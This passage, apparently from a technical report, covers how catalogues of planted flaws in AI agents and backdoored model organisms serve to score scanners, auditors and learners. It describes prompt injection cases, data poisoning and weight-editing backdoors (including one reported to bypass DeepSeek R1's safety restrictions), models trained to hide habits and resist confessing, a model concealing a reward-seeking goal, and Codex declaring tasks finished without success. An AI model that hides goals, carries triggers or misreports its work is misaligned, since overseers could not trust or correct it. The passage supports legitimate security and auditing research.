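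The root cause is harder to settle. RAGBot seems to fit CWE-1427, MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, which covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that stops the model from telling that data apart from the developer's instructions. But MITRE adds that an indirect injection may have a different root cause if the product should never have trusted the outside source.

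In the protected copy, RAGBot-AIM, the model still obeys the document, so whatever is wrong with the prompt is still wrong. AIM stops the leak with a permission check, and the absence of such a check is CWE-862. A developer might instead remove the tool for outgoing requests, which would suggest CWE-250, running with unnecessary privileges. (MITRE lists "Excessive Agency" as an alternative name for it.) Restricting the addresses the tool can contact would suggest CWE-918, failing to make sure that a request goes to the expected destination. MITRE's page on CWE-1427 includes a real case of this last kind, where prompt injection made a service fetch data from any address the attacker chose. MITRE records it as a chain of CWE-1427 and CWE-918.

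A catalogue could therefore give more than one CWE number for RAGBot and state which repair each one implies. It could also grade how well each entry matches an outside list. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) compares its entry for leaks of personal data with seven such lists and rates four of the matches exact, two close and one narrow. On that scale, CWE-1427 is probably a close match for RAGBot, and goal hijack looks like an exact one.

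### When two entries are one flaw

Kyze-Labs advertises 28 tools, 19 categories and 38 challenges, but none of these is the number of flaws. The count of tools also leaves out a hidden administrative tool that players are meant to discover.

Suppose an office assistant has three tools, which read, change and delete files. All three use the same function to fetch a file, and the function doesn't check who owns it. A customer can therefore read, change or delete another customer's files. The makers could count this in several ways:

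| Counting rule | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| One for each repair | 1 |
| One for each tool that reaches the mistake | 3 |
| One for each tool and each way of giving the order (asking directly, or planting a document) | 6 |

The choice can change how two scanners compare. Say the catalogue also contains seven unrelated flaws, each reachable in one way. Scanner A reports the missing check through all three tools and finds nothing else, while Scanner B misses it but finds three of the other flaws. If the makers count tools, there are ten flaws and each scanner has found 30% of them. If they count repairs, there are eight flaws, and Scanner A has found 13% and Scanner B 38%.

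Counting repairs is usually the better rule for scoring, because a developer who adds the ownership check to the shared function stops all three attacks. The entry should still list the three tools, since a tester needs to try each one after the repair. The count of six is also misleading because the planted document works only if the assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection, which should have its own entry.

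The makers can test whether they have one flaw or several by making one repair and repeating every attack. If each tool had its own copy of the faulty code, repairing the reading tool would leave the other two vulnerable, and the correct count would be three.

The repair has to remove the cause, though. On Kyze-Labs' intermediate setting, the server blocks database commands that delete data. This could stop one player from destroying a table but still let another use the same unsafe query to read it. Someone who treated the block as a repair would wrongly count two flaws.

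Difficulty settings can also inflate a total. *MCPGoat*, another insecure MCP project, has 26 challenges at three levels each, for a total of 78 flags, the secret strings that prove a success. The total excludes a fourth, secure level, where every documented attack should fail. It is a fair count of things to solve, but a reader could easily mistake it for 78 different flaws. Counted the same way, the 38 challenges in Kyze-Labs, which has four settings, would become 152 without any new flaws being added.

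Chains of flaws need a similar rule. If an attack uses three flaws that already have entries, the chain counts as a new exercise but not as a new flaw. Fixing any one of them may break the chain, but the other two still need to be fixed.

### Reading a coverage table

A coverage table shows which types of weakness a catalogue contains in which components. Here is one for the imaginary office assistant, with each flaw counted once per repair:

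| Component | Prompt injection | Missing authorisation | Command injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | 2 | | |
| File server | | 1 | |
| Mail tool | | | 1 |

The file server's 1 is the missing ownership check, which would be a 3 if the makers counted tools.

An empty cell shows that the catalogue has no entry, but not why. The document reader may never run commands, which would make command injection impossible. The makers may have tried command injection on the file server and found no flaw. Perhaps nobody has checked whether the mail tool requires authorisation. If a scanner then reported flaws in these cells, the document reader's would be a false alarm and the file server's probably would be too, but the mail tool's might be a native flaw. The makers could distinguish these cases by marking the cells "impossible", "tested" or "unknown".

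In their entry for leaks of personal data, Galdon Clavell and colleagues list three ways a leak can happen and have tests for two. They keep an empty slot for the third, where one customer's data reaches another customer, so a reader can see that the test is missing.

An empty column may also result from how entries are labelled. Direct prompt injection is the only one of Kyze-Labs' 19 categories that isn't used to label any challenge. Kyze-Labs defines it as harmful text in what a user sends to a tool. SQL injection also reaches a tool that way, but the challenges that involve it have the more specific label.

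A filled cell can also overstate coverage. Security teams often colour in a chart of MITRE ATT&CK, the older counterpart of ATLAS for ordinary computer systems, to show which techniques they can detect. Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, asks whether a rule tagged with a technique detects every meaningful way of carrying it out. MITRE's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* examined 144 detection rules for Windows and concluded that such tags alone don't show the depth or quality of coverage.

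A single cell of a catalogue can also contain tests with very different results. Galdon Clavell and colleagues use published results for an early version of GPT-4 that had personal email addresses in its input. It revealed none of them when the prompt contained no example of a leak, 51% after one example and 84% after three. All three tests belong in the same cell, and a catalogue that included only the test with no example would make the model look safe.

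## What documented flaws make it possible to measure and teach

Anyone who scans a live product can check what the scanner reports, but not what it misses, because nobody knows how many flaws the product has. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes SCAN-MCP, a scanner that produced 150 reports when its makers ran it on 100 real MCP servers. They tested each report on an isolated copy of the server and confirmed 124, or 83%. Some of the other 26 may also be real, since the makers couldn't confirm attacks that needed a login or an outside service they didn't have.

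SCAN-MCP's makers couldn't tell what share of all the flaws it had found, but they learned that it had missed some. With its filters switched off, it produced 519 reports. They confirmed 168 of these, including all 124 they had confirmed with the filters on, so the filtered version had found 74% of the flaws they could confirm. Its share of all the flaws may be much lower, because a flaw that both versions missed appears in neither count. A vulnerability catalogue provides a test set with known flaws, which the makers note could measure this share, at least for the flaws in the set.

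### Recall, precision and false alarms

Suppose a test system has 40 components with one planted flaw each, and 40 hardened twins, which are copies of those components without the flaw. A scanner reports 30 of the flawed components and 6 of the twins:

| | Scanner reports a flaw | Scanner reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed component | 30 | 10 |
| Hardened twin | 6 | 34 |

Four measures follow from these counts:

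| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of planted flaws that the scanner finds | 30 ÷ 40 | 0.75 |
| Precision | Share of the scanner's reports that are right | 30 ÷ 36 | 0.83 |
| False alarm rate | Share of sound components that it wrongly reports | 6 ÷ 40 | 0.15 |
| Difference | Recall minus false alarm rate | 0.75 − 0.15 | 0.60 |

The 10 in the top right corner and the recall are known only because of the catalogue, and the false alarm rate can be calculated only because of the twins.

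OWASP's Benchmark is a Java web application with 2,740 small test cases, each containing either a real flaw of one type or code that only looks flawed. OWASP scores tools on it by subtracting the false alarm rate from recall. It explains this choice with three useless tools that would all score 0. The first flags everything, so its recall and false alarm rate are both 1. The second reports nothing, so both rates are 0. The third guesses at random, so its two rates are equal on average. A tool that flags sound code more often than flawed code gets a negative score.

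Real tools can do this badly. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tests two freely available ones on recorded sessions of an AI agent, some of which contain a successful attack:

| Tool | Recall | False alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's MCP scanner | 0.159 | 0.163 | −0.004 |
| Falco | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

Cisco's scanner, in the offline mode used here, compares the descriptions of an agent's tools with fixed patterns. It could not detect 52 of the 82 tampered servers because they had changed only what a tool did, not its description. Other servers used wording that its patterns didn't cover. Falco monitors a running program's requests to the operating system. Its default rules, written for servers, treat opening a command shell or reading the password file as suspicious, and the agent did both in ordinary use. Falco's perfect recall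 could therefore mislead someone who saw no measure of its false alarms.

In the same experiment, the researchers also tested detectors they had trained on other sessions from their collection. XGBoost, the best known of these methods, reached a recall of 0.922 with a false alarm rate of 0.038. It had an advantage over the two ready-made tools, which had never seen such sessions. Because the researchers knew which sessions contained attacks, they could also determine that XGBoost and Cisco's scanner missed the same 49 of 731.

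Subtracting the false alarm rate from recall treats a missed flaw and a false alarm as equally bad, which may not suit the user. A scanner with a recall of 0.60 and no false alarms scores 0.60, as does one with a recall of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.30. A small team that has to check every report by hand might prefer the first, while a bank about to launch an agent might prefer the second. Some tools can't be adjusted to suit both. A language model that judged the recorded sessions had a recall of 0.73 at a false alarm rate of 0.07. With false alarms capped at 5%, its recall fell below 0.01, because it had given so many sessions the same confidence score that no cut-off could separate them.

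Precision is the easiest measure to misuse because it depends on the number of sound components. The example has one sound twin for every flawed component. Suppose a real product has the same 40 flawed components among 4,000 sound ones, and the scanner performs just as well. It still finds 30 flaws, but it also raises 600 false alarms, so its precision drops from 83% to under 5%. To predict the workload, a buyer should apply the recall and false alarm rate from the test to an estimate of the real product's size.

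Counting misses by type can also show a tool's maker what to build next. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) scored three scanners on 260 MCP servers, some with known flaws and some without. The paper's new scanner raised no false alarms and missed 7.7% of the vulnerable servers, while each of the other two missed more than 60%. Its misses involved kinds of flaw that it couldn't yet look for, such as SQL injection. The servers without known flaws are a weaker test than hardened twins, though, because if one of them had a native flaw, a scanner that correctly reported it would be marked as raising a false alarm.

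OWASP warns that most of its test cases are much simpler than real applications, so a tool will usually do worse on real code. It also does not publish results for individual commercial tools, because their licences probably forbid it. It has published an average and anonymous scorecards for six commercial tools tested in 2016. A buyer may therefore have to run the test privately.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

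Testers can also use planted flaws to estimate how many native flaws a program has. Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, credits this method, called error seeding, to Harlan Mills, who described it at IBM in 1972. One member of a team plants a known number of errors in a program, and the others look for errors of any kind. Mills assumed that if they find 70% of the planted errors, they have probably found about 70% of the native ones too.

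Let S be the number of planted flaws, s the number of those that the testers find, and n the number of native flaws that they find. The estimated total of native flaws is then

N = S × n ÷ s

If testers find 15 of 20 planted flaws in an agent, along with 9 native ones, the estimated total is 20 × 9 ÷ 15 = 12 native flaws, which would leave 3 still to find.

This is only right if planted and native flaws are equally likely to be found. If native flaws are half as likely to be found, testers who find 75% of the planted ones will find only 37.5% of the native ones. Nine is 37.5% of 24, so the estimate should have been 24, with 15 left to find instead of 3. More generally, if a native flaw is r times as likely to be found as a planted one, the estimate has to be divided by r. The test doesn't measure r, and representative flaws are hard to plant because, as Pfleeger points out, nobody knows what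 the native ones are like before finding them. Records from similar projects can help, but makers of AI agents have few old projects to draw on.

Chance adds to the uncertainty. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, showed how to calculate confidence limits for Mills's estimate. Twenty planted flaws are too few for much precision. By a rough calculation, testers who find 15 of the 20 could plausibly have a true recall anywhere from 53% to 89%, so the estimate of 12 becomes a range of about 10 to 17. That range still assumes that planted and native flaws are equally easy to find.

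Pfleeger also describes a method that needs no planted flaws. Two teams test the same program separately. In Pfleeger's example, one team finds 25 faults and the other finds 30, with 15 in common. The first team has found half of the second team's faults, so it has probably found about half of all the faults, which gives an estimated total of 50. But both teams tend to find the easy faults, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. This problem would be especially likely with two scanners that use similar rules, or two AI testers built on the same model.

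Experiments have produced conflicting results on how well planted errors imitate native ones. In *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, researchers made 408 versions of 17 programs that did the same job, planting one error in each version. Both planted and native errors ranged from easy to very hard to find, which gives Mills some support. But errors of the same type were not equally hard to find, and a planted error occasionally corrected a native one.

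A much larger experiment gave less favourable results for planted errors. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers on 20 targets, using more than 80 years of processor time. Fuzzers are programs that feed another program huge numbers of altered inputs and wait for it to crash. They found most of the planted bugs in many of the targets, but none of the 50 native bugs that already had CVE numbers. In one version of a program that identifies file types, the fuzzers together found all 72 planted bugs and none of the 4 known native ones. Mills's formula would give an estimate of 72 × 0 ÷ 72 = 0 native bugs.

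A related formula from Pfleeger makes the mistake look even worse. If testers find all S planted faults and no native ones, their confidence that the program has no native faults is S ÷ (S + 1). With 72 planted faults, that confidence is 98.6%, even though the program has at least four native faults.

Bundt and colleagues think the main reason is where the bugs were. The software that planted them tended to put them along the target program's usual path, which fuzzers reach quickly. Native bugs were often further away. The earlier experiment used small programs written for the same task, which may have had fewer remote places where an error could occur.

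The fuzzing results come from ordinary software, and nobody knows the value of r for AI agents. It's probably well below 1 in systems made for teaching, because a maker who wants learners to succeed will give each flaw a fairly clear route from the attacker's text to the harmful action. Recall on planted flaws is still useful for comparing tools, but it's a poor basis for estimating how many flaws remain in a product.

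### Using native flaws as the answer key

One way to avoid the problem of difficulty is to score tools on flaws that nobody planted. Liang and colleagues did this with AgentXploit-Bench, a collection of 72 publicly reported flaws in 12 AI agent projects. They used a language model to narrow down the reports, then checked the remaining ones by hand. They kept a flaw only if it could do concrete harm, the vulnerable version could run without private systems, and a program could check whether an attack had worked.

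The benchmark has three modes, which separate finding a flaw from exploiting it. These are the average results for Liang and colleagues' own system, AgentXploit, over three runs:

| Mode | What the tester gets | What it has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis only | The code | Trace a route from the attacker's input to the dangerous operation | 71.8% |
| Exploit only | A description of the flaw and a running copy | Carry out the attack | 88.0% |
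| End to end | The code and a running copy | Both | 59.3% |

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, succeeded on 38.4% of the flaws end to end, and on 46.3% when it could process as much text as AgentXploit. Both systems used GPT-5.1-Codex, a model from 2025, so current models would probably do better.

In the first full run, AgentXploit failed on 29 flaws. It never found the route for 20 of them, and it found the route but couldn't complete the attack for the other nine. Because the results separate these two stages instead of giving only a single failure rate, its makers know that better searching would help more than better attacking.

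The answer key also showed how often Codex stopped too soon. Over three rounds of 72 flaws, it made 216 attempts at its normal budget. In 92 of them it declared the job finished without a successful attack, and in 88 of those it still had budget left. On a live product, many of these runs would have looked as if there were no flaw to find.

Native flaws add realism because ordinary developers left them by accident, among thousands of lines of unrelated code. However, they aren't spread evenly across projects. GPT Academic, the program for working on research papers, supplied 22 of the 72 flaws. In the first run, AgentXploit succeeded on 86% of these but only 48% of the flaws in the other 11 projects, so the overall success rate depends partly on how many flaws GPT Academic supplied.

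The key is also incomplete, since AgentXploit found eight vulnerabilities that weren't in it, and this makes false alarms hard to count. Liang and colleagues checked all five reports their system made on one project, OpenHands. Two were valid and within the benchmark's scope, one was a real problem outside it, and two were wrong. Precision is 40% or 60%, depending on whether the real problem that wasn't in the key counts as correct. Liang and colleagues say that their main score shouldn't be read as complete recall.

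Bundt and colleagues also point out that known bugs may favour tools that resemble the ones that found them. A flaw that every existing method overlooks has no public report, so it can't enter the benchmark, but a maker can plant one like it. It therefore makes sense to score a tool on both planted and native flaws and report the results separately. A tool that does well on the planted flaws and badly on the native ones has probably learned only to handle exercises.

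### Seven attacks and a circular answer key

The published scores for Damn Vulnerable AI Agent, the fleet of insecure agents, illustrate two ways to read too much into a number. OpenA2A tested each agent with seven attack texts. The intervals below are 95% Wilson intervals, calculated as if the seven texts were a random sample of the attacks that the agent might face:

| Agent | Attacks that worked | Published rate | 95% interval |
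|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBot | 0 of 7 | 0% | 0% to 35% |
| HelperBot | 1 of 7 | 14% | 3% to 51% |
| CodeBot | 2 of 7 | 29% | 8% to 64% |
| MemoryBot | 2 of 7 | 29% | 8% to 64% |
| LegacyBot | 6 of 7 | 86% | 49% to 97% |

CodeBot's rate is twice HelperBot's, but the difference is a single attack. SecureBot blocked all seven attacks, as OpenA2A notes ("correctly blocks all attacks"), but there would be a 13% chance of this even if a quarter of similar attacks could succeed. The intervals may also be too narrow, because OpenA2A chose the texts to cover six categories instead of drawing them at random.

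Running the same seven texts again would give the same answers, because the replies are fixed in the default mode. To measure the rate to within about 10 percentage points either way, OpenA2A would need roughly 100 different attacks.

Larger catalogues have the same problem to a lesser degree. In the example with 40 planted flaws, the scanner's recall of 75% has an interval of 60% to 86%. Suppose a second scanner, tested on the same flaws, finds 26 instead of 30. Only the flaws that one scanner found and the other missed help to tell them apart. Perhaps the first scanner found six that the second missed, and the second found two that the first missed. If the scanners were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still happen 29% of the time, so this evidence doesn't justify paying much extra for the first one.

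The other trap concerns the scenario folders. As their expected checks are the ones that OpenA2A's own scanner, HackMyAgent, raises, the answer key is circular. An invented folder with ten real weaknesses shows how far this can distort a comparison. HackMyAgent can detect six of them, so the key lists those six. A rival scanner detects eight, including four of the six in the key:

| Scanner | Score on the key | True recall |
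|---|---|---|
| HackMyAgent | 6 of 6 (100%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Rival | 4 of 6 (67%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The better scanner loses, and a careless scorer would also count its other four findings as false alarms.

An answer key can favour its maker's tool without being fully circular. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner for agent code and a new benchmark of 42 flaws. The scanner found 40 and raised six false alarms, while Semgrep, a general code scanner, found 10 and raised none. Ten of the 42 flaws are in MCP configuration files, which Semgrep doesn't analyse for security, so the choice of flaws accounts for part of the gap. Without those ten, the new scanner would have found 30 of 32 flaws and Semgrep 10, which is still a large difference.

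Some of the flaws reproduce CVEs that other people found, and the key includes one flaw for which the new scanner had no working rule. Both facts suggest that Zhang and colleagues didn't simply copy their tool's output. But they chose the samples and knew what their tool could do. The 100% recall they report separately on artificial examples is even weaker evidence. Their table also lists 11 hits and 26 misses for Bandit, another general scanner, for a total of 37 flaws rather than 42. Bandit's published recall of 29.7% would be 26.2% if it were scored on the full list. In a fairer test, one group would plant or collect the flaws and another would build the scanner.

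### Testing the same flaws after every change

OpenA2A's circular key works well for regression testing, or checking that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. If HackMyAgent raised six warnings on a folder last month and raises five today, someone has probably damaged a rule. The developer can notice this without knowing how many weaknesses the folder contains. OpenA2A provides a script that runs this check on all the folders at once.

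Open Agent AI Security uses deliberately insecure agents to test Praxen in a similar way. After each code change, an automatic test of about 30 seconds recreates saved reports and compares them with the originals. This test doesn't scan any agents, so it can show that Praxen still prints its reports properly but not that it still finds flaws. To check whether it does, a developer runs a full scan of one insecure agent. HelperBot is the quickest to scan and has the most stable score, while FinBot is the standard example of a deliberately vulnerable system. A stable score helps because Praxen's scores can vary, and a small drop on a less stable agent might not reflect a real change in Praxen.

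Developers can also repeat the attack on a repaired flaw in every later version to check that the repair still holds. When the flaw depends on a live model, one failed attack is weak evidence that the repair works. If an attack used to succeed 30% of the time and the repair did nothing, the chance that every attempt fails drops below 5% only after nine attempts.

Changing the model can change the results even if the rest of the system stays the same. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a security task in which they had to find a piece of information, complete several other steps and then use the information. Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed. Checkpoints during the task showed that in many of the failed runs it had never found the information, although the problem had looked like poor memory. When the researchers told the model which services were websites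 and which expected a remote login, it found the information in 95.4% of runs, compared with 65.5% when they gave it an equally long message with no useful advice.

The same advice had the opposite effect on Gemini 3.7 Flash. A team that tuned its test on the older model and then switched could have made its AI tester worse, and might have blamed the new model. Regression tests therefore need a new baseline for each model. The checkpoints also help teams interpret a missed flaw, because a tester that never reached the vulnerable component might still have been able to recognise the flaw there.

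### Training people

Planting errors to train people is an idea at least as old as Mills's estimate. In 1970 Gerald Weinberg suggested adding random errors to programs to cure programmers' overconfidence. The errors would be recorded but hidden from the programmers, who could see how many they found. He borrowed the idea from radar stations, where planted signals kept operators alert during long hours at a screen.

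Learners get clearer feedback from a deliberately insecure AI system than from a live product. Someone who studies a live product for a day and finds nothing can't tell whether the product is secure or the search was poor. In FinBot or Damn Vulnerable AI Agent, the learner knows there is a flaw to find and sees at once whether an attack has worked. A teacher can give a whole class the same flaw, see where people get stuck and decide when to offer a hint.

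Solving an exercise is only indirect evidence of a useful skill, because the learner may have recognised the type of puzzle or remembered an attack from another course. The exercises also teach learners to expect a flaw, since every challenge has a solution. In ordinary security work, most components don't have the flaw the tester is looking for, and the tester has to decide when to stop. Teachers could help by mixing in hardened twins without saying which components are sound. They could then measure a learner's false alarm rate as well as recall, as they would for a scanner.

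There seems to be no published controlled trial of whether deliberately insecure AI systems teach people better than other kinds of training. The case for them rests mainly on their popularity and on long experience with WebGoat, Juice Shop and similar projects. That experience makes it plausible that they help, but people who choose to practise on such projects are probably more motivated than most, and might have learned as much from a good book.

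An employer could run a simple trial by randomly assigning developers to a day with FinBot or a day of lectures on the same flaws. A few weeks later, both groups would examine an unfamiliar agent with planted flaws and hardened twins, and the employer would compare their recall and false alarm rates. Asking both groups to build a small agent and counting the flaws would be an even better test, because most developers will spend far more time writing agents than attacking them.

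## Models trained to contain known faults

Most of the planted flaws described so far are in software, such as a file server that skips an ownership check, and a developer can find the faulty line and change it. Researchers also plant faults in the model itself by training it to misbehave in a way they have chosen. These faults are in the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, so nobody can trace them to a line of code. Researchers call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. They mostly use these models to test methods of finding hidden faults.

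### How training puts a fault into the weights

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The usual way to make one is to tamper with the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how a US intelligence research programme did this to models that recognise traffic signs. The makers added a coloured polygon to some pictures of one sign and labelled them as a different sign. They also added the polygon to pictures of other signs but kept the correct labels. The model therefore had to learn that the polygon matters only on the first sign, instead of treating the polygon itself as a sign.

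In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase. One TrojAI backdoor made a model answer the user's question correctly and then shift to advertising a fictional product. The model also produced advertisements that weren't in its training data.

Planting a backdoor doesn't require much data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A backdoor can also be added without training, by editing the weights directly. Reese and colleagues describe a method that did this to two older language models with only 15 ordinary examples and their altered counterparts.

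Other faults have no trigger phrase. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden habits in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in two ways. They trained some copies on 6,000 conversations, half showing the habit and half ordinary. They trained other copies on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a fictional model, PRISM-4, had shown the habit. These copies behaved as the documents described when a system prompt later identified them as PRISM-4.

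These models often admitted the habit when asked, which would have made the search too easy. The researchers attacked the models with prompts designed to extract a confession, had another model rewrite the confessions so that they no longer revealed the habit, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. For half of the models they used a stricter method, which also penalised the original confessions. Both methods made confessions much rarer, and the stricter one worked better.

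### When a trained-in fault is a vulnerability

A backdoor is a security vulnerability because anyone who knows the trigger can set it off. A model that flatters every user is also faulty, but flattery alone gives an attacker nothing to exploit. The same is true of several AuditBench habits, such as one model's tendency to get far peppier as a conversation goes on.

A fault that has a trigger isn't necessarily a vulnerability. Another AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Anyone can claim to be one, but someone who lies about it usually gains only praise. The fault would be more serious if a company relied on the model's feedback to decide which code to release.

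Some faults serve an attacker without any trigger. Banerjee and Aarne describe "secret loyalties", where a model works towards an attacker's goals in any situation. They think current models lack the awareness and independence for this. AuditBench also has a behaviour called Secret Loyalty, but it is much milder. The model subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy. Banerjee and Aarne would probably class this as ideological bias, which they consider the least worrying result of tampering because ordinary tests can find it.

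An attacker who plants a bias like this does so during training and needn't do anything afterwards. A model could also pick up the same bias from carelessly chosen data, and its behaviour might be identical. Whether the bias is evidence of a security breach depends on how it got there, which may not be clear from the weights.

Attackers can already reach the training data of commercial models. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text created a backdoor that let users bypass the model's safety restrictions. The researcher planted it deliberately, but DeepSeek had no entry for it in any catalogue.

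### TrojAI's clean and backdoored models

TrojAI began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Its premise was that a buyer receives a finished model from someone else and cannot see how it was trained. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other test teams produced 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged in size from a few small layers to 9 billion parameters.

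Some models classified pictures or answered questions about a text, and others looked for malware in PDF files. A few controlled a simulated agent that had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. In one version, the trigger was a cross-shaped pattern of lava squares, and an agent that saw it would walk into the lava instead of avoiding it.

Research teams received some models as labelled examples and wrote programs to detect backdoors. NIST ran these programs on a second set of models that the teams never saw, and kept a third set to check whether a program had become too closely fitted to the second. In later rounds the teams received fewer examples, sometimes just one clean model and one backdoored one.

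The main measure eventually became the ROC-AUC, the chance that a program gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Perfect detection scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

Two approaches worked best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but it did worse on large models, where the backdoor's effect on the weights is relatively small. Trigger inversion reconstructs an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful approach, particularly on larger models.

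A backdoor that fires only some of the time can be harder to detect. For one round with language models, NIST released a backdoored model only if its trigger worked more than 95% of the time. Four teams had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 on that round's test set. The testers then tried their programs on 12 models with weaker backdoors, which NIST had left out of the round. The results varied greatly, and the worst program did about as well as guessing. The original test set also had only 12 models, so the perfect scores were not strong evidence. In an earlier round on question answering, though, weaker backdoors lowered the typical program's ROC-AUC by less than 0.05.

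False alarms were a problem throughout. Clean models sometimes learn shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker may be able to exploit a shortcut much like a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans". A program that flags one is marked wrong under the answer key, although it may have found a flaw that nobody planted.

TrojAI also tested repairs, and scored them by a measure called fidelity:

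Fidelity = (A − A′) ÷ A × C′ ÷ C

Here A and A′ are the attack's success rates before and after the repair, and C and C′ are the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs before and after. A repair that cuts the attack's success from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81% has a fidelity of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The second factor lowers the score when the model loses accuracy, which is necessary because the easiest way to remove a backdoor is to make the model useless.

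Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain it is gone. They also found that a detector built for one kind of model often fails on another, and that many detectors depended on details of a particular round, such as how long the models had trained. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team. The researchers describe large language models as an unsolved "security crisis" because the possible triggers are too numerous to search and may be ideas rather than fixed phrases.

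### From four teams to an AI investigator

TrojAI's programs mostly had to detect whether a model had a backdoor, while an auditor also has to find out what is wrong with the model. In 2025 Anthropic ran such an audit as a game, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The researchers trained a model to seek high marks from its reward model (the program that grades a model's answers during training), even where the grading was wrong, and to conceal this aim. Four teams that didn't know the aim then searched for it, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three found it.

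The teams could choose from several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to label. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the teams' success to inspecting these features.

The game showed that an audit can uncover a hidden goal, but one model and four teams are too few to estimate how often audits succeed or to rank the techniques. People also can't replay the game once they know the answer. Several of the game's makers later tested AI agents, which can start afresh each time, on the same model in place of the human teams.

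AuditBench has 56 models. Each has one of 14 habits, and each habit appears in four versions, because there are two ways of planting it and two ways of training against confession. The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It questions a model for a fixed budget and then makes ten guesses about the hidden habit. An audit succeeds if any of the ten is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools:

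| What the investigator could use besides chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the model write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| A helper that starts many of the model's replies for it | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

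The three best tools rely on the model's tendency to continue text in the style of its training data. For instance, the model that favours Anthropic researchers generated imaginary users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator noticed this, compared how the model treated different users, and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. The investigator rarely identified it through chat alone.

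Without a helper to write varied prompts, the same three techniques did no better than chat. The investigator often didn't use them. For example, in two-thirds of the audits where text completion was available, the investigator never used it. Honesty steering made the audits worse because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

Tools that read a model's internal activity helped in some cases. One model argues against AI regulation when a user mentions particular laws. In the version trained on documents, with the milder training against confession, the investigator found this behavior in 1 of 16 audits by chat and 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders, but in 15 of 16 using text completion with a helper.

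The success rate is a lenient measure of recall because nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. Every model in the set has a hidden habit, so the audits also can't measure a false alarm rate as TrojAI does with its clean models. Llama already had some odd habits before the training, so an investigator could correctly report one of those and still fail.

### What to record about each model

An entry for a trained-in fault needs the same kinds of information as one for a software flaw, but some of it is harder to supply. These are examples from TrojAI's language-model round and from AuditBench:

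| Field | TrojAI | AuditBench |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Produces a fixed response | Gives only positive feedback to certain users |
| Trigger | A phrase such as "mercury laboratory thermometer" | A user from Anthropic |
| Training method | Further training on text with the phrase and response | 6,000 conversations or 40,000 documents, then training against confession |
| Clean comparison | Models without a backdoor | Llama before the training |
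| Proof that it took hold | Trigger works more than 95% of the time; general knowledge stays above a set score | Share of 50 test scenarios in which the habit is clear |

The catalogue entry for AuditBench also has to include the system prompt that identifies the model as PRISM-4, because testers may not see the trained habit without it.

A high success rate on inputs with the trigger doesn't alone prove that a model has learned a backdoor. A model that misbehaves on 90% of inputs with the trigger and 85% of inputs without it has hardly learned the trigger. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, therefore measured both rates. They trained medical models to favour certain answers because of a patient's sex, age or race, and tested each model on pairs of cases that differed only in that detail.

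They also recommend checking that the model is otherwise normal. In one comparison, two models had learned the same false facts about baking cakes and showed them equally often, in 71% of tests, but one chatted normally while the other got stuck repeating itself. A catalogue that recorded only the 71% would make them look equivalent. Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 earlier projects and found that all reported how often the behaviour appeared, but few reported even partly on the model's general chat ability. They credit AuditBench with only the first measurement, which seems a little harsh, because Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether their models could still follow instructions.

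The damage to a model's other abilities can sometimes be reduced. Wang and colleagues averaged the weights of a trained model with those of the original. For a model trained to be biased by age, a mix of 80% trained and 20% original weights kept the bias about as strong and brought the model's other abilities closer to the original's.

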